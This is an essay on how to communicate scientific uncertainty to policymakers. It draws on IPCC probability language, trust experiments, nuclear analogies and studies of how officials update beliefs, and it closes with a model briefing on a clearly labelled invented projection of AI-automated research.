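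Most readers also interpret words such as "very likely" differently than scientists intend. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. In every sample, their answers were closer to 50% than the intended probabilities were. Readers therefore underestimate a danger that scientists call "very likely" and overestimate one that they call "very unlikely". Readers could make both errors with warnings about AI, since some experts think catastrophe is probable and others think it is remote.

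A second group saw the range beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Their answers were closer to the official meaning, and they distinguished the terms better. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of people read the terms as the IPCC meant them when they saw only words, and 40% did when they also saw numbers. Most people still gave a different answer when the correct one was printed in front of them. One of the researchers thought people's opinions were affecting how they interpreted the terms.

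Budescu also wants the IPCC to move the boundaries to where ordinary readers would put them. When he and his colleagues tried this on the British and Australian answers, agreement rose from 26% to around 40%. But unlike printing the numbers beside the words, this change would make "very likely" mean something weaker in new reports than in old ones, which could confuse anyone comparing them.

Numerical likelihoods also need explanation. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out that the IPCC calculates its likelihoods with both frequentist and Bayesian statistics. Frequentist methods treat probability as how often something would happen over many repetitions, and Bayesian methods treat it as a degree of belief. He concludes that an IPCC likelihood expresses only how compatible the evidence is with a claim, according to the method used.

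Figures about AI differ even more in how they were produced. Forethought's 60% is a share of simulation runs, while Jack Clark's 60% is his own judgement. An official who sees only "60%" cannot tell which kind of figure it is.

In the executive summary of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues write that AI progress could plausibly slow down by 2030, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically because AI speeds up AI research. They give no probabilities for these outcomes, though elsewhere they cite a median expert forecast that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. Their caution is defensible, because experts disagree far more about an intelligence explosion than about electricity use. But an official can't tell from "plausible" how much of a budget to spend on preparing for dramatic acceleration.

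### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Scientists often leave out uncertainty because they fear it will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, that tested whether it does. In the first, 1,122 participants read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or past global warming. One group saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second saw the same figure with a range, 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

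On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.5 without any mention of uncertainty, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the vague sentence. Only the vague sentence caused a statistically significant drop. It also slightly reduced trust in the report's writers, which the range did not. This makes sense because a range shows readers how large the uncertainty is, whereas "somewhat higher or lower" leaves them to guess.

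In the first four experiments combined, stating a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, but the vague sentence reduced it by 0.55. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of a real article on the BBC News website answered questions. Those who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as other readers did.

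In one experiment, readers trusted a number less when they saw a range without a central figure, or a figure followed by "±99,000", but not when they saw a central figure with both ends of the range. The word "estimated" didn't reduce trust either, but readers didn't notice that it expressed doubt. GovAI's summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues relied on similar words, "could" and "preliminary".

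Participants also seemed unable to judge how wide a range was. When van der Bles and colleagues doubled the width, participants did not find the number more uncertain. Policymakers could therefore dismiss METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 for the speed-up at Anthropic as a technical detail unless a briefing explains what each end would mean.

These experiments used official statistics about the past and present, but people tend to dislike uncertainty more when they are making decisions about the future. The experiments also didn't test what happens when someone attacks the statisticians. An opponent can quote a range as an admission of ignorance, much as Caspar Weinberger stressed the uncertainty of nuclear winter. People hostile to immigration trusted migration figures less than others did, but a stated range affected both groups in the same way, which is encouraging because AI is becoming a partisan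 subject.

A range for one number does not capture uncertainty in the rest of the argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined part of a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to release. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent, a company would need to be about 99.3% confident in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95.

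If a catastrophe requires seven independent steps and each is 90% likely, its overall chance is only 48%. The chance is higher if the steps tend to occur together or if several routes lead to the same disaster. Officials therefore need to know which step is least likely, which is hard to find in a long list of equally weighted caveats.

### What an analogy brings with it

In May 2023, hundreds of prominent AI researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison with nuclear war quickly conveys the scale of the danger, but it also suggests particular remedies. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a regulator like the one that oversees American nuclear plants.

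Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, find the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons useful in one respect. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, and advanced AI needs specialised chips, so governments can control a scarce physical input. But bomb-making involves processes that have no peaceful purpose, whereas the same AI system can help to design a medicine or a nerve agent. People can also copy a trained AI system far more easily than they can move a reactor. Most AI builders are private companies, which produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments produced two.

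For these reasons, Klyman and Piliero would put more effort into restricting behaviour than the technology. They cite a US-Soviet agreement that required ships to give notice of dangerous manoeuvres, and suggest similar notice of AI incidents or large training runs. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 resembles the proposed notice of AI incidents.

Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack make a different objection in *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). They argue that comparing AI to a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. They think nuclear winter is a closer comparison because AI disrupts global systems through long and uncertain chains of effects. Their examples are disinformation, polarisation and mass-produced fake media, which are already happening.

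Nuclear winter is a closer comparison for an intelligence explosion than the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, because people know both only from models. Both could also harm the country that caused them. But automated research would give its owner an advantage until it went wrong, whereas the smoke that causes nuclear winter benefits no one. A politician who thinks only of nuclear winter may therefore underestimate how hard it would be to persuade companies to stop automating research.

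An analogy is safest when the writer says which feature it illustrates. For example, "We know of this danger only from models, as with nuclear winter" is a fair comparison that an official can check. Calling the danger "as dangerous as nuclear war" makes a claim about its severity, which needs separate evidence.

### Who controls the summary

Government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line and by consensus. A single country can therefore hold up a sentence, but the scientists can refuse wording that contradicts the full report. Bengio and colleagues, however, had full discretion over the text of the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it, but these experts gave "technical feedback only". Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also commented on drafts.

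Line-by-line approval gives rival governments a text that all of them have accepted, so they can start negotiating without first arguing about the science. But the process is slow, and the wording has to be acceptable to the most reluctant country. Approval also doesn't bind later leaders. American delegations had approved IPCC summaries for decades before President Trump claimed in 2026 that the panel had admitted its projections were wrong.

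The *International AI Safety Report* can include findings that a government dislikes. Under the UK government's 2024 notice on its procedures, the report should explain where and why experts disagree, and may record dissenting views. But no government has to accept the findings. A disclaimer states that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, so a minister can praise it without acting on it. The list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, where companies develop most of the leading systems.

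Even without line-by-line approval, the AI report included a figure that was already out of date. In February 2026 it gave 2.5 hours as the length of the longest software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate, but METR had published a figure of more than five hours the month before. Negotiation between governments would have added several weeks to the delay. An annual report is better suited to explaining what a measurement means than to giving its latest value.

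Neither body tells governments which policy to choose. This protects the scientists from accusations of campaigning, but someone else has to connect the finding to a decision.

### How officials respond to evidence

Few experiments have tested whether research changes what a government does. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with the leaders of 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, 764 officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would help in their town. On average, they were then willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to learn the result of a real study. Those who saw a result generally moved their estimates towards it, and moved further when the study was large, but about a quarter did not change their estimates.

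The second experiment measured whether municipalities adopted a policy. At a convention attended by 1,818 mayors, the researchers invited a randomly chosen half to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers, which studies had found to increase payment. Of those invited, 38% came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of municipalities in the comparison group were using such letters, and attending the session had raised the chance of using them by 10 percentage points. Across all invited mayors, the increase was about 4 points, because most did not attend. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that some mayors may simply have learned that the letters existed, and that a recommendation without any research might have worked as well.

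Officials who use research may still misjudge how reliable it is. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) surveyed people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, including government officials, aid staff and researchers. Participants estimated the effect of a development programme, saw new results with confidence intervals, and then revised their estimates.

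Ideally, people give more weight to a new result the more precise it is. Suppose an official thinks AI makes research 1.2 times as fast, and a new study says 2 times. If the study's margin of error is as large as the official's own, the standard rule for combining evidence puts the official's updated estimate halfway between them, at 1.6. If the study's margin is twice as large, the study gets a fifth of the weight, and the updated estimate is 1.36. Someone who ignores margins of error would make the same adjustment in both cases.

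Vivalt and Coville found that participants gave too little weight to how precise a result was, and more weight to results that were better than they had expected. Together, these biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the evidence justified, and to be too sure of it. Officials and researchers did not differ significantly in these biases. Participants paid more attention to precision when they saw the sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval.

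The preference for good news may not be universal, since the Brazilian experiment found little sign of it. Nobody seems to have tested whether officials show it when judging dangers, but if they do, they will learn too little from a study that finds AI riskier than they thought.

Tax letters are cheap, simple and easy to stop sending, and a mayor can see within a year or two whether they work. A limit on automated AI research would be expensive and contested, and there are no trials of it. The Brazilian results are therefore a good reason to present research to officials in person, along with something they can do about it, but they are weak evidence that officials would accept an expensive measure because of a model.

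Climate negotiators are a closer comparison. At the Paris climate conference in 2015, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries for *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*. More than half were negotiators, and eight led their delegations. The policymakers gave probabilities for different amounts of warming by 2100, saw climate models' predictions, and gave their probabilities again. They put less weight on the models than on their own earlier views. European business students who started from similar views moved closer to the models' predictions than the policymakers did.

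The negotiators' caution may have been partly reasonable, because future warming depends on what governments agree to, and negotiators knew more about that than the students did. Bosetti and colleagues also found that negotiators responded more when they saw individual models' estimates beside the overall range than when they saw the range alone. The students responded the same way to both formats, so a format that doesn't help students may still help officials.

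For AI, this suggests showing separate estimates side by side. An official could see METR's estimates of 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers, and the 1.2 implied by OpenAI's data, with a line on how each was calculated. A single range of 1.2 to 1.9 would hide that the figures measure different things.

### One finding written twice

Suppose a research group publishes a study based on the simple feedback equation in Forethought's argument. The first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, and the exponent r, which measures how strongly software improves with research effort, lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The study is invented, but the numbers follow from the equation. A newspaper might run this headline:

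> AI to become 32 times more powerful in two years, scientists warn

A briefing for a parliamentary committee could put it this way:

> If an AI company hands all its software research to AI systems, the study projects that its software will become 32 times as efficient in about 30 months (range 24 to 44). The study does not estimate whether or when a company will do this. The range reflects uncertainty about how much each round of research improves the software, but not about the main assumption, that the AI systems will have enough computing power for their experiments. Without it, progress could be much slower. The time between doublings would help show which case is correct. The third doubling would take about 5 months in the fastest case and 8½ in the slowest. In the fastest case, the 32-fold improvement would come only 8 months after that doubling. The committee must decide whether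 to require companies to report these times every quarter, starting before any company fully automates its research. The study does not show whether such research should be limited.

The headline uses the fast end of the range, drops the condition and presents efficiency as power. The briefing puts the condition in the same sentence as the number, because a condition stated elsewhere is easily lost, as happened with Hansen's three scenarios. It includes a central figure because readers in one experiment trusted a range less without one. It also proposes requiring companies to report such data, because they can otherwise keep it private, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence.

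The briefing gives no probability that a company will automate all its research, because the equation cannot produce one. If the committee wants a figure, the writer can add a forecast in a separate sentence and name the person who made it, so that nobody mistakes a judgement for a result of the model.

Nobody has tested this format on officials who have to make decisions about AI. A legislature could do so cheaply by giving half its staff the briefing and the other half a conventional summary, then asking both groups a week later what condition the projection depended on and what the committee had to decide. The briefing is more than ten times as long as the headline, so someone will shorten it. If only one sentence is kept, it should be the first, because it states both the condition and the range.
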